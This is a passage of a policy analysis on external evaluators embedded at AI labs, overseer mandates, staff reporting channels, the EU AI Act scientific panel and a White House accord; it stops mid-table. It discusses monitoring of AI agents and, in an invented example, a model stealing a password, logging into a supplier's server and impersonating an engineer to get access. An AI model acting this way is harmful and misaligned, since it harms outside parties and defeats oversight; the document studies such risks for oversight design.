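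A longer stay would have given the reviewers more time to check the agents' work, but they would still have needed the agents. Reading 1,300 transcripts at 50 hours each would take one person more than 30 working years. A model from another company could have provided a second opinion, but OpenAI would have had to share its transcripts with a competitor. An openly available model running on OpenAI's own machines would have avoided that problem, though it might have been less capable.

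OpenAI allowed the team to describe the scope and terms of their work, but could redact any other non-public information. The team's private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 such quotations, so the team paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also had the team remove part of one agent's name to protect its intellectual property. At the top of the report, the team state that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four AI developers, opens with a similar statement.

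Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge a subtler influence in a footnote. METR relies on good relationships with companies, and the team knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They write that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers can't learn from a statement about redactions which sentences the evaluators softened themselves.

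### Who controls what evaluators publish

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

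In the negotiations that followed, however, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to a mid-October Reuters report. In a later Reuters story carried by NDTV, a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

The fear of losing trade secrets is reasonable. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that companies worry an evaluator who has studied one laboratory's training methods might later work for another. Hackers may also target the evaluator's organisation. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models and later probed its public systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic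 also worries that some details of its safety work could help malicious actors.

Evaluators often need the same information that companies want to protect. For example, an evaluator looking for the cause of bad behaviour would naturally want to know how a laboratory rewards its model during training, but so would a competitor. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that this overlap was leading to disputes and redactions.

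A laboratory can reduce the risk of leaks without editing the evaluator's conclusions. It can require her to work on devices that stay in the building, and her contract can make her wait before joining a competitor. Some facts will still be too sensitive to print, which justifies removing them but does not justify giving the laboratory a veto over the whole report.

METR's own proposal, published on 14 October, asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR as writing that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". This would include the training code and the company's simulation tools.

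Timely publication matters because AI systems change quickly. METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents in a pilot that ended on 11 August, but their public report appeared ten weeks later, on 22 October. It described the system as it was on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding that system during the pilot. A company that cannot veto a report may still be able to delay it until the findings are out of date.

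### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the day after METR's proposal. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval.

The agreement is part of a three-tier system. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. The third tier adds access similar to an employee's, and METR is so far the only evaluator in it.

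OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The company linked them to its commitments under the voluntary White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The assessors have different tasks:

- METR looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It can sample saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring records from that run, and it sets its own priorities within those limits. A broader assessment of monitoring depends on further agreement.
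- Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, examines whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this.
- Transluce, an AI research laboratory, checks the quality of the tests that OpenAI uses to judge whether its models are aligned.
- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of AI models, helps to monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish findings.

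The table compares the main terms of Anthropic's agreement with METR, the summer pilot and OpenAI's November agreements.

| | Anthropic and METR, October | METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI, July–August | OpenAI's four assessors, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of team members | Anthropic chose METR; the team is six METR employees | METR and Redwood each sent one researcher | OpenAI approves each team member in many cases |
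| Systems and code | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams use, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Internal code and documentation, on OpenAI's devices | Selected models, data and records, depending on the task |
| Staff interviews | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, with similar exceptions | Some technical staff | Apollo and Transluce: staff whom OpenAI has approved |
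| Time on site | Office space at Anthropic | Three weeks, with an escort | Apollo: four months; Transluce: a six-week engagement |
| Approval before publication | None | The evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary | Apollo: two public reports, with limits on using what staff say; Transluce: no public results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI could redact sensitive information | Apollo: confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
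| Disclosure of redactions | METR can say whether it thinks they were justified | The evaluators could not disclose them independently | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
| Reported by | NDTV, Infobae | CNA | Mother Jones, thezvi, Boise State Public Radio |

The right to disclose redactions is especially valuable to readers. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report on the pilot and published a much less detailed account. Its readers could not tell how much of the difference came from the agreement to publish only a summary and how much from redactions. But the pilot was partly a trial of the arrangement itself, and the evaluators did not intend it to make the monitoring system fully transparent, as UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future.

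Under the Anthropic agreement, METR can tell readers that a redaction was unjustified without revealing what Anthropic removed. This gives Anthropic a reason not to redact embarrassing findings, because a public complaint might attract more attention than the finding. If METR would normally object to a serious redaction, its silence is also some evidence that Anthropic made none.

But METR can only object to the removal of something it has seen. If Anthropic changed its model's architecture so that the model did more of its reasoning in a form people can't read, the model would be harder to monitor, but METR might not learn why, because the agreement keeps architecture off limits. The exception for legally privileged information could also limit what METR sees after an incident, because a company can ask its lawyers to lead the internal investigation and then claim privilege over some of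 the results. Anthropic could narrow both gaps by telling METR whenever it withholds something relevant to a risk, and under which exception.

### Is this employee-level access?

Anthropic's agreement comes fairly close to what Amodei promised, but Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, doubts it is enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, leaving parts of the company unexamined. He also wants the number of embedded evaluators to grow as models become more capable.

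Krell seems right that six people can't cover everything, especially given Wijk and colleagues' experience with the transcripts. A team that size can still investigate a few important questions thoroughly, but readers may mistake a report on those questions for a finding that the whole company has no problems. METR has said it will describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work, which should help.

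Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is useful, but bank examiners get their access from the law, whereas METR has access because Anthropic invited it. A bank that dislikes its examiners' findings also cannot choose a different regulator. Bank examiners usually keep their findings confidential, which works because the regulator can order the bank to change. METR has no such power, so its influence depends much more on what it can publish.

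OpenAI's agreements are further from Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which can show what employees told each other when they first noticed a problem and may not tell an outsider in an interview.

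OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The blogger thezvi welcomes the four projects as worthwhile work by credible organisations, but points out that none of them tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He considers such testing the main job of an embedded evaluator.

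OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

This is a reasonable defence of a first trial. Access to unreleased models and training records is valuable, and OpenAI may learn from short projects before it agrees to longer ones. But it doesn't show that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. An ordinary employee can usually message a colleague without asking the company to approve the conversation. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment of the training run would be narrower than the one METR had proposed. The defence would be more convincing if OpenAI published a target date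 for providing the access Altman described and the steps it will take to provide it.

### The October dismissals

Employees can tell an evaluator which documents to ask for, but only if they are willing to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the company's ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He leaves open whether this justified the dismissals.

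All three later criticised OpenAI's November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge, and say the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during the week of the departure. Balesni asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already made a public commitment, but "Nobody had a good answer".

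OpenAI's reason for dismissing the three researchers and their criticism of the agreements could both be sound. An employee might break a legitimate confidentiality rule by giving evaluators information they need. To judge the dismissals, outsiders would need to know what the researchers shared, with whom, and with what permission.

The dismissals may discourage other employees whatever the answer. An engineer who wants to tell an assessor about a problem now has to consider that three colleagues lost their jobs after working with outsiders on safety. If she isn't sure what OpenAI allows her to disclose, she may withhold even information she is allowed to share.

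### A protected channel between staff and evaluators

Suppose 200 people worked on a training run and four of them know that something went wrong. If the laboratory chooses 20 people for interviews, it can leave out all four, but if the evaluator chooses the 20 at random, she has a 35 per cent chance of interviewing at least one of them.

Now suppose any employee can approach her in private. If each of the four has a 50 per cent chance of doing so and they decide independently, she has a 94 per cent chance of hearing from at least one. If fear of dismissal reduces each employee's chance to 10 per cent, her chance falls to 34 per cent, and this channel is no better than random interviews. A protected channel is therefore much more useful if employees feel safe using it.

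Employees first need clear permission to share information with outside reviewers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Laboratories should write this permission, and its exceptions, into employees' confidentiality agreements. They should also protect employees who make honest mistakes, since an engineer may find it hard to explain a fault without mentioning the model's architecture.

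Conversations between staff and evaluators also need to be private. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which will probably deter nervous employees from making contact. METR's team at Anthropic works on company hardware, which employers can often inspect, so staff may also need a way to reach evaluators outside the company's systems.

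Employees' conversations with evaluators may not stay private, so employees also need protection from retaliation. If an employer dismisses someone soon after she has spoken to an evaluator, the employer should have to show that it had another reason. Otherwise she might have to prove that the stated reason was a pretext, as a data protection officer might, even though the employer holds most of the evidence. An outside arbitrator could examine the confidential details without publishing them.

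Evaluators must also be able to use what employees tell them. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a safety monitor was switched off for a weekend. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo cannot access the relevant logs, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would know that information was missing, but might never learn that the monitor had been off.

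Apollo's rule has a legitimate purpose. A single employee may be mistaken or have a grudge, and a company can't easily answer an anonymous accusation. But a right of reply would also address these problems. The evaluator could give the company ten working days to respond to the claim and provide any relevant logs, and then publish the claim, the response and her view of how strong the evidence is. If the company said the claim was a trade secret, the outside arbitrator could decide whether she had to leave it out.

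## How an overseer's mandate is defined

An overseer's mandate is the written statement of what she is to achieve, which matters she covers, and what powers and duties she has. Even if an evaluator has a secure post, full access to a laboratory's records and the right to publish, the laboratory can still object that a finding was outside her remit. Whether that objection succeeds depends on her mandate. A caseworker's mandate may be two lines in a job description, while an embedded evaluator's is usually a contract, which outsiders may never see.

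A full mandate has six parts. The table gives two wordings of each for an invented evaluator at an AI laboratory.

| Part | Vague wording | Precise wording |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Support the safe development of AI | Find behaviour in the laboratory's models that could seriously harm people outside it, even if this delays a release |
| Scope | Relevant models and systems | Every model the laboratory trains, from the first day of training |
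| Powers | Appropriate access | Read any training record, question any employee in private, halt a training run for 72 hours |
| Triggers for action | Raise significant concerns as appropriate | Report within 24 hours if a model enters a computer system without its owner's permission |
| Reporting line | The relevant team | The board's safety committee, with a copy to her own employer |
| Who may amend it | (nothing) | The committee and her employer together, and never during an open investigation |

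Drafters often neglect the last part. If the laboratory can rewrite the scope with a week's notice, the other five parts protect the evaluator only until that notice period ends.

A mandate also needs to state the overseer's purpose carefully, because an overseer may have more than one. Gaube and colleagues give the example of safety as the primary goal and efficient operation as a secondary one. If a mandate lists both without ranking them, whoever appraises the overseer can decide which comes first. Article 14 of the EU AI Act states a purpose but leaves others to define the triggers and the reporting line.

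### Vague and broad, rules and standards

A mandate is broad if it covers many cases, and vague if competent readers would disagree about which cases it covers. "Every model the laboratory trains" is broad but fairly precise. "Significant problems with the March release" is narrow and vague.

Suppose an evaluator could make 100 findings during a contract. A broad, precise mandate clearly covers 90 of them and clearly excludes 10. A vague one clearly covers 20, clearly excludes 30 and leaves 50 open. The vague mandate covers only 20 findings if the laboratory decides the open cases and excludes them all to hear as little as possible, but it covers 70 if the evaluator decides them and includes them all.

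Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, defines in advance what is allowed, while a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves that to whoever judges the case later. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow pointed out in 1992 that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply. If a rule costs 100 to write and 1 to apply, and a standard costs 10 to write and 4 to apply, the rule becomes cheaper after 30 cases. A benefits office that decides thousands of similar applications should therefore rely mostly on rules, while an evaluator who may meet a particular danger only once needs more standards.

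A vague standard can become clearer over time. Doctors owe their patients reasonable care, and generations of court rulings have given that phrase a fairly definite meaning, but there is no comparable body of rulings yet for AI evaluators.

### How a vague mandate weakens independence

A vague mandate gives an appointer three ways to control an overseer without changing her pay or term. He can reinterpret her task, for example by telling an evaluator who took the job to look for dangers that her role is to advise engineers. He can rule an unwelcome finding out of scope. He can also dismiss her for poor performance when nobody has defined good performance. A rule that allows removal only for cause gives her little protection, because "neglect of duty" means little if her duties are undefined.

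Both the overseer and the laboratory can exploit a vague mandate, but the vagueness usually favors the laboratory. An evaluator could read "relevant models and systems" to include everything at the laboratory, but she would usually need the laboratory's cooperation to act on that reading. The laboratory can act on a narrower reading by doing nothing.

When a mandate has to be vague, a neutral interpreter can make up for much of the vagueness. German law, for example, lets an employer dismiss a data protection officer only for "just cause". The phrase is imprecise, but it protects the officer because a court decides what it means.

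### One incident under two mandates

The evaluator in the table finds in training records that during a coding exercise, a model copied a password from a file and logged in to a supplier's server. The model stayed logged in for four minutes and changed nothing. The laboratory plans to release a later version of the model in two weeks.

Under the vague mandate, her contact at the laboratory thanks her and says this is a matter for the security team. The version that logged in will never reach the public, so he doubts it is a "relevant" model, and nothing happened to the server, so he doubts the concern is "significant". She writes to the board anyway, and he complains that she went around "the relevant team". The next spring, the laboratory lets her contract lapse because she did not provide the support it expected. He may have been sincere throughout, and an arbitrator who compared his conduct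 with the mandate would find little to object to.

Under the precise mandate, the training record is in scope and the login triggers a report, which reaches the safety committee the next day. The overseer can also halt the training run. Managers may still think she is overreacting, but to call the finding out of scope they would have to deny a fact, such as that the model logged in or that the supplier had not agreed to it. Anyone could check these facts by reading the server's log and calling the supplier. The committee could still read her report and do nothing, and the laboratory could still let her contract lapse without giving a reason, but it would have a harder time claiming that she hadn't done her job.

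A month later, the model writes to the supplier's help desk, poses as an engineer and receives a working account. The precise mandate requires a report if a model enters a system without the owner's permission. The help desk gave permission, but to an engineer who doesn't exist. A manager who reads the mandate literally could say no report is due. The evaluator might have had a better argument under the vague mandate, since few people would deny that a model lying to get into a server is a significant concern.

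### The case against precision

One objection to precise mandates, illustrated by the help desk incident, is that they invite evasion. If the evaluator reviews only models above a certain size, the laboratory can train one just below it. This can happen without anyone planning it, because engineers who find reviews tiresome will drift towards choices that avoid them.

The other objection is that a precise mandate removes the judgement that a human was meant to provide. If the laboratory could list every condition that should raise an alarm, it could write a program to check for them more consistently than a person would. The human is there for the cases that nobody listed. An evaluator with a checklist may also stop looking for problems once she has completed it.

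Both objections are good, but they mainly concern the triggers. Knowing where to send a report or who may amend the contract takes no judgement, and an evaluator seems to gain nothing from doubt about which records she may open. Drafters can therefore define those parts as precisely as possible.

The triggers can combine a list with an open clause. For example, the evaluator could also be required to report "any behaviour that in her opinion could seriously harm people outside the laboratory". This clause leaves the dangers unspecified but makes her the judge of them. A manager who disagrees with her opinion can't easily deny that she holds it. With this clause, she would have reported the help desk incident.

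The open clause will produce some false alarms. These false alarms do little harm if the clause only allows the overseer to report, but much more if it allows her to halt a training run. A laboratory could therefore reasonably let her halt a run only in response to the listed triggers, at least until it has seen how she uses the open clause.

### Two economic models

Economists have modelled both sides of this dispute. In a 1991 paper on agents with several tasks, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom asked how an employer should pay someone when it can measure only part of that person's work.

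Suppose an evaluator is content to work 40 hours a week and doesn't mind how she divides them between running a list of agreed tests and searching for dangers that nobody listed. Her employer can count the tests but can't measure the searching. On a flat salary, she has no reason to neglect either task, so she will split her time as her employer asks, say 20 hours on each. If the employer adds even a small bonus for each completed test, an hour of testing pays better than an hour of searching. She may then work 50 hours, all on testing. If testing is of little use without the search, the employer would do better to pay no bonus.

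Holmström and Milgrom proved that paying a fixed salary with no bonus can be the best policy when tasks compete for a worker's attention and one of them can't be measured. If the tasks helped each other, a bonus for one could improve both. The two economists also showed that splitting the job can help, with one person paid a bonus for the measurable work and another paid a salary for the rest.

The result is about how work is rewarded rather than how it is defined, so it doesn't prove that precise mandates are harmful. An employer can define the agreed tests exactly and still pay a flat salary. But managers tend to praise what they can count, and someone who hopes for promotion will respond to praise much as she would to a bonus.

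Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole (1999) studied officials who work hard mainly to impress future employers. Employers estimate an official's talent from her results, which also depend on effort and luck. In a simple version of the model, where talent and luck vary equally, an extra unit of effort on one of *n* tasks raises their estimate by 1/(*n* + 1). The increase is a half if she has one task and a fifth if she has four, because employers who see more results give each one less weight. If all four tasks draw on the same energy, she works less in total than she would on one.

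An unclear mission makes this worse. If observers don't know which task an official was pursuing, they learn less about her from a good result, so she gains less from achieving it. The three economists took this as support for the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who had argued from case studies that government agencies work better with clear missions.

Nobody in the model is hostile to the official or tries to reinterpret her task, so the model gives a separate reason to avoid vague mandates that applies even if the appointer means well. It doesn't show that a vague mandate makes an overseer less independent. It also assumes that observers admire good work. If an evaluator's likely next employer is a laboratory that prefers lenient evaluators, a clear mission may only help the laboratory see how lenient she was.

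The two models are compatible, because an employer can give the evaluator a clear mission with few tasks and also avoid rewarding her for the part of her work that is easy to count.

### Nine roles for a human in the loop

A mandate can be precise about duties and still leave out why there should be a human at all. In "Humans in the Loop" (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish nine roles that a person may have in an algorithmic decision. For the caseworker in the benefits office, they would look roughly like this:

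- Corrective: she catches errors, bias and unusual cases that the algorithm handles badly.
- Resilience: she takes over or shuts the system down when it fails.
- Justificatory: she gives the applicant reasons for the decision.
- Dignitary: she ensures that the applicant deals with a person.
- Accountability: she answers for the decision.
- Stand-in: her presence serves as evidence that human values had a place in the decision.
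- Friction: she slows the process, so that the office can't refuse ten thousand people in an afternoon.
- Warm body: she keeps a job that automation would otherwise have ended.
- Interface: she helps applicants to use and understand the system.

Crootof and her co-authors argue that the law must specify which of these roles it requires, because each has different needs. A caseworker who is there to correct errors needs the file, some training and enough time. One who is there to give applicants a sense of dignity needs patience and perhaps a private room, and one who is there to be accountable, in the most minimal sense, needs only a name and a signature. If the law requires only that a human be involved, the office can choose the least demanding role and claim to have complied.

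An overseer's roles can also conflict. An office that wants her to add friction should be glad if she spends an hour on each case, while one that wants her as its interface with the public would prefer her to work quickly. If she never overrides the algorithm, she may be failing as a corrector but doing perfectly well as an interface.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of correction: taking over when an AI system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so that the pair does better than either would alone. Someone who can take over from a failing system might be bad at spotting a subtle error, so a mandate to "correct the system where necessary" is still rather vague about what the overseer must be able to do.

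The three legal scholars use "human in the loop" to mean someone involved in a particular decision, so their list fits the caseworker better than the evaluator. But a laboratory can have equally mixed motives for inviting an evaluator. It may want her to find faults, reassure customers or share the blame if something goes wrong.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an overseer who is there to take the blame a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the system and its makers.

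One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light went out when the system told the valve to close, whether or not it had closed. The operators therefore thought the valve was shut, made the wrong decisions, and received much of the blame.

A vague mandate makes this kind of blame easier, because a manager can read it narrowly when the overseer asks for power and broadly once something has gone wrong. Suppose the caseworker must "ensure fair outcomes". When she asks for more time per file, her manager can say that fairness doesn't require it. When a newspaper reports a wrongful refusal, he can say that ensuring fair outcomes was her job.

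Sterz and colleagues argue that the causal power, knowledge and self-control an effective overseer needs are also what make her morally responsible, so blaming her is misplaced when she lacks them. They warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace where everyone ignores what the overseer does. An overseer with only pseudo-options can watch harm happen but can't prevent it. Gaube and colleagues worry that her presence will convince others that the system is under control.

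Some overseers deserve part of the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. According to the police, the safety driver had been streaming a television show on her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had a working brake and could intervene, but her job was to spend hours watching a car that mostly drove itself. Sterz and colleagues use a similar case, a person monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, as an example of work so dull that a normal person cannot stay attentive. Both the driver and the company that designed her job probably deserved blame.

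A drafter can guard against this by listing, next to each duty, the power, information and time it requires. If the office can't give the caseworker time to check for unfairness, it should remove that duty from her mandate and take responsibility for any unfairness.

### The EU scientific panel's power to raise an alarm

Under Article 68 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission set up a scientific panel of outside experts to advise its AI Office, mainly on general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The Commission appointed 60 experts in June 2026. They mostly give advice, but the Act also empowers them to raise an alarm about a particular model by issuing a "qualified alert".

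The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to issue an alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions of Article 51 for models with systemic risk. Those conditions include a presumption for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

The computing threshold is nearly a rule, while "concrete identifiable risk" is a standard that is hard to apply. If a new model hides its reasoning from its developers, some experts would call that a concrete risk and others a reason to worry about risks nobody has identified. But the panel decides whether it has reason to suspect such a risk, so the vagueness does the panel little harm at this stage.

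The scientific panel loses that advantage once it has sent the alert. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" then use its powers to assess the matter, but it doesn't have to do so or explain why it hasn't. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can demand information from a developer and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate the model itself. The Commission doesn't need an alert to demand information, so an alert adds pressure but no legal authority.

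The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains the rest of the mandate. Members may start work on an alert on their own initiative, which is a valuable freedom. But the regulation provides pay only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so an expert who drafts an unrequested alert would apparently do it unpaid.

An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, which is 31 if all 60 seats are filled. If only 40 members vote, more than three quarters of them must support the alert. The panel's rules of procedure can also provide for a "silence procedure", which counts members who don't object as agreeing. If it applied to alerts, absent members would help an alert pass instead of blocking it. The panel adopts its rules of procedure by majority vote, but only on a proposal from its secretariat and with the secretariat's agreement.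 The AI Office, which receives the alerts, jointly runs the secretariat and so has a say in how the panel votes on them.

The panel also depends on the Commission for evidence. To request information from a developer, the expert whom the Commission has appointed as rapporteur for the task needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 of its 60 members. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and it can refuse if it foresees a risk to confidentiality.

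Panel members serve renewable two-year terms, and the Commission chooses whom to reappoint. It may dismiss an expert who breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality. These grounds are reasonable, but an expert who went public about an ignored alert could be dismissed if the alert contained a developer's confidential information. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for trade secrets and similar information, but the article on publication doesn't explicitly mention alerts.

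The independence rule is also ambiguous. It bars an expert from being an employee of an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect her independence, but it refers only to the expert and not to her employer. The European Commission lists Hjalmar Wijk of METR among the members, and METR has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Nothing suggests that he has broken the rule, and the Commission publishes every member's declaration of interests. But a developer that disliked an alert could argue that METR's agreements disqualify him, and the Commission would interpret the rule.

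The power to amend the mandate is better divided. Only the EU's legislators can change the wording of Article 90. The Commission can adjust the computing threshold in Article 51, but the European Parliament or the Council can block the change. The Commission can also change the implementing regulation, including the voting threshold and term lengths, but Article 68 requires a procedure that involves the member states.

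So far the panel has worked mostly through cooperation. In October 2026 it held a special meeting on models that had escaped their developers' control. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it then contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment. The Commission reports no alert. The panel may not need alerts while the AI Office wants its questions. It would need them if the AI Office lost interest, and the word "may" in Article 90 would matter most then. A duty to answer each alert within, say, 30 days and publish the reasons would leave the decision with the Commission but make the panel harder to ignore.

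### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four layers of oversight that each company promised:

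1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and ensure that they don't hack systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses the same controls.
4. An "independent committee of the board of directors" that oversees the work, receives reports from the teams and auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

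This structure is sensible because it gives both insiders and outsiders a reporting line to the board, which many corporate promises lack. Its scope is also broad, since the word "like" lets an auditor look beyond the three listed dangers.

The weak point is the standard that the auditor applies. She assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Suppose a company designs a monitor to read one in every thousand of its agents' actions. If the monitor does that, the auditor can truthfully report that it is operating as intended. Read literally, her task doesn't include judging whether one in a thousand is enough. A broader reading would include it, on the ground that the company intended to be safe, but the company has as good a claim as she does to say what it intended.

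Most of the other parts are vague or missing. The accord requires the company to "partner with" an auditor but does not specify how often audits take place, what access the auditor gets, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. It sets no trigger for an urgent report and gives nobody the power to stop a release. It calls the auditor and the committee "independent" but does not define whom they must be independent of, so a company could argue that a director who owns a large amount of its stock qualifies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

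OpenAI linked its November agreements with four assessors to the accord. Apollo's study of OpenAI's safeguards fits the third layer fairly well, and Goodfire's debugging work fits it less well. None of the four has the general task of checking whether OpenAI's controls work. The accord doesn't specify how many of a company's controls an outsider must assess, so it is hard to say whether OpenAI has kept its promise.

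The accord's signatories promised to meet regularly to update their standards and best practices, so they will fill in their own overseers' mandate, and each of them gains if it stays undemanding. Early standards often start vague, and defenders of the accord could reply that six competitors would never have agreed so quickly on a precise text and that nobody yet knows which controls work best. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" while noting that other questions remain unanswered.

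The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress copied the four layers word for word, a regulator or a court would still have to decide what "independent" and "as intended" mean. Until then, each company can at least publish in advance what its controls should achieve, such as how many of a hundred planted break-in attempts a monitor should catch.

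## Writing oversight duties that an auditor can check

A precise duty can still be impossible to audit. A caseworker told to "read every application carefully before confirming a refusal" will have little doubt about what to do. But an auditor a year later will find only a list of confirmations and can't tell whether she read the applications.

Her supervisor may know better, because he sits across the room from her. Economists who study contracts, such as Oliver Hart, would call her diligence observable but not verifiable, meaning that the people involved can see it but can't prove it to a court or anyone else who wasn't there. An auditor also has little reason to rely on the supervisor's word, since he works for the office under audit and probably wants it to pass.

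A duty is auditable if a third party can tell from evidence whether the overseer performed it. A log of when the overseer opened each file is better evidence than her supervisor's memory, provided her office can't edit the log afterwards.

### Structure, process and outcome

In 1966 the physician Avedis Donabedian proposed assessing medical care by its structure, process and outcome. Auditors can assess oversight in the same way:

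- Structure is what the office has in place before any case arrives, such as a trained person with the power to stop the system. An auditor can read the training record and try the stop button.
- Process is what the overseer does, such as reviewing each case before the office sends its decision. Logs and notes can establish most of this.
- Outcome is what her work achieves, such as the share of errors she catches. To check it, an auditor needs to know which of the system's outputs were wrong.

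Structure is the easiest to prove, but a stop button can work in an office where everyone is afraid to press it. Evidence of process can also mislead, because a caseworker can review 10,000 cases and miss every error. Outcomes matter most to applicants, and Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by its outcome, which is that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. But outcomes depend partly on luck. If the algorithm made no errors in March, a caseworker who checked nothing that month would have missed none. An auditor therefore needs some evidence of process even where she can measure outcomes.

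### Rewriting a vague duty

Suppose the caseworker's job description includes the duty to "monitor the system and intervene where necessary". She could glance at a screen once a week and claim to have done this. The table replaces the phrase with five duties, each specifying something the phrase left open. The figures in the table are invented.

| Duty | Evidence | Test and threshold |
|---|---|---|
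| 1. A caseworker on the trained list reviews every recommended refusal before the office sends it | Training register, review log, record of letters sent | Match every refusal to an earlier review by someone on the list; no exceptions |
| 2. She opens the supporting documents and notes the fact that best justifies the refusal | File-access log, her notes | Draw 60 refusals at random; in all 60 she opened the documents and they contain the fact |
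| 3. She overrides a refusal if the system overstated the applicant's income by more than £50 a month, or if she thinks it wrong for another reason, which she records | Payslips, the system's input data, override log | Recalculate the income in 200 refusals she confirmed; none is more than £50 too high |
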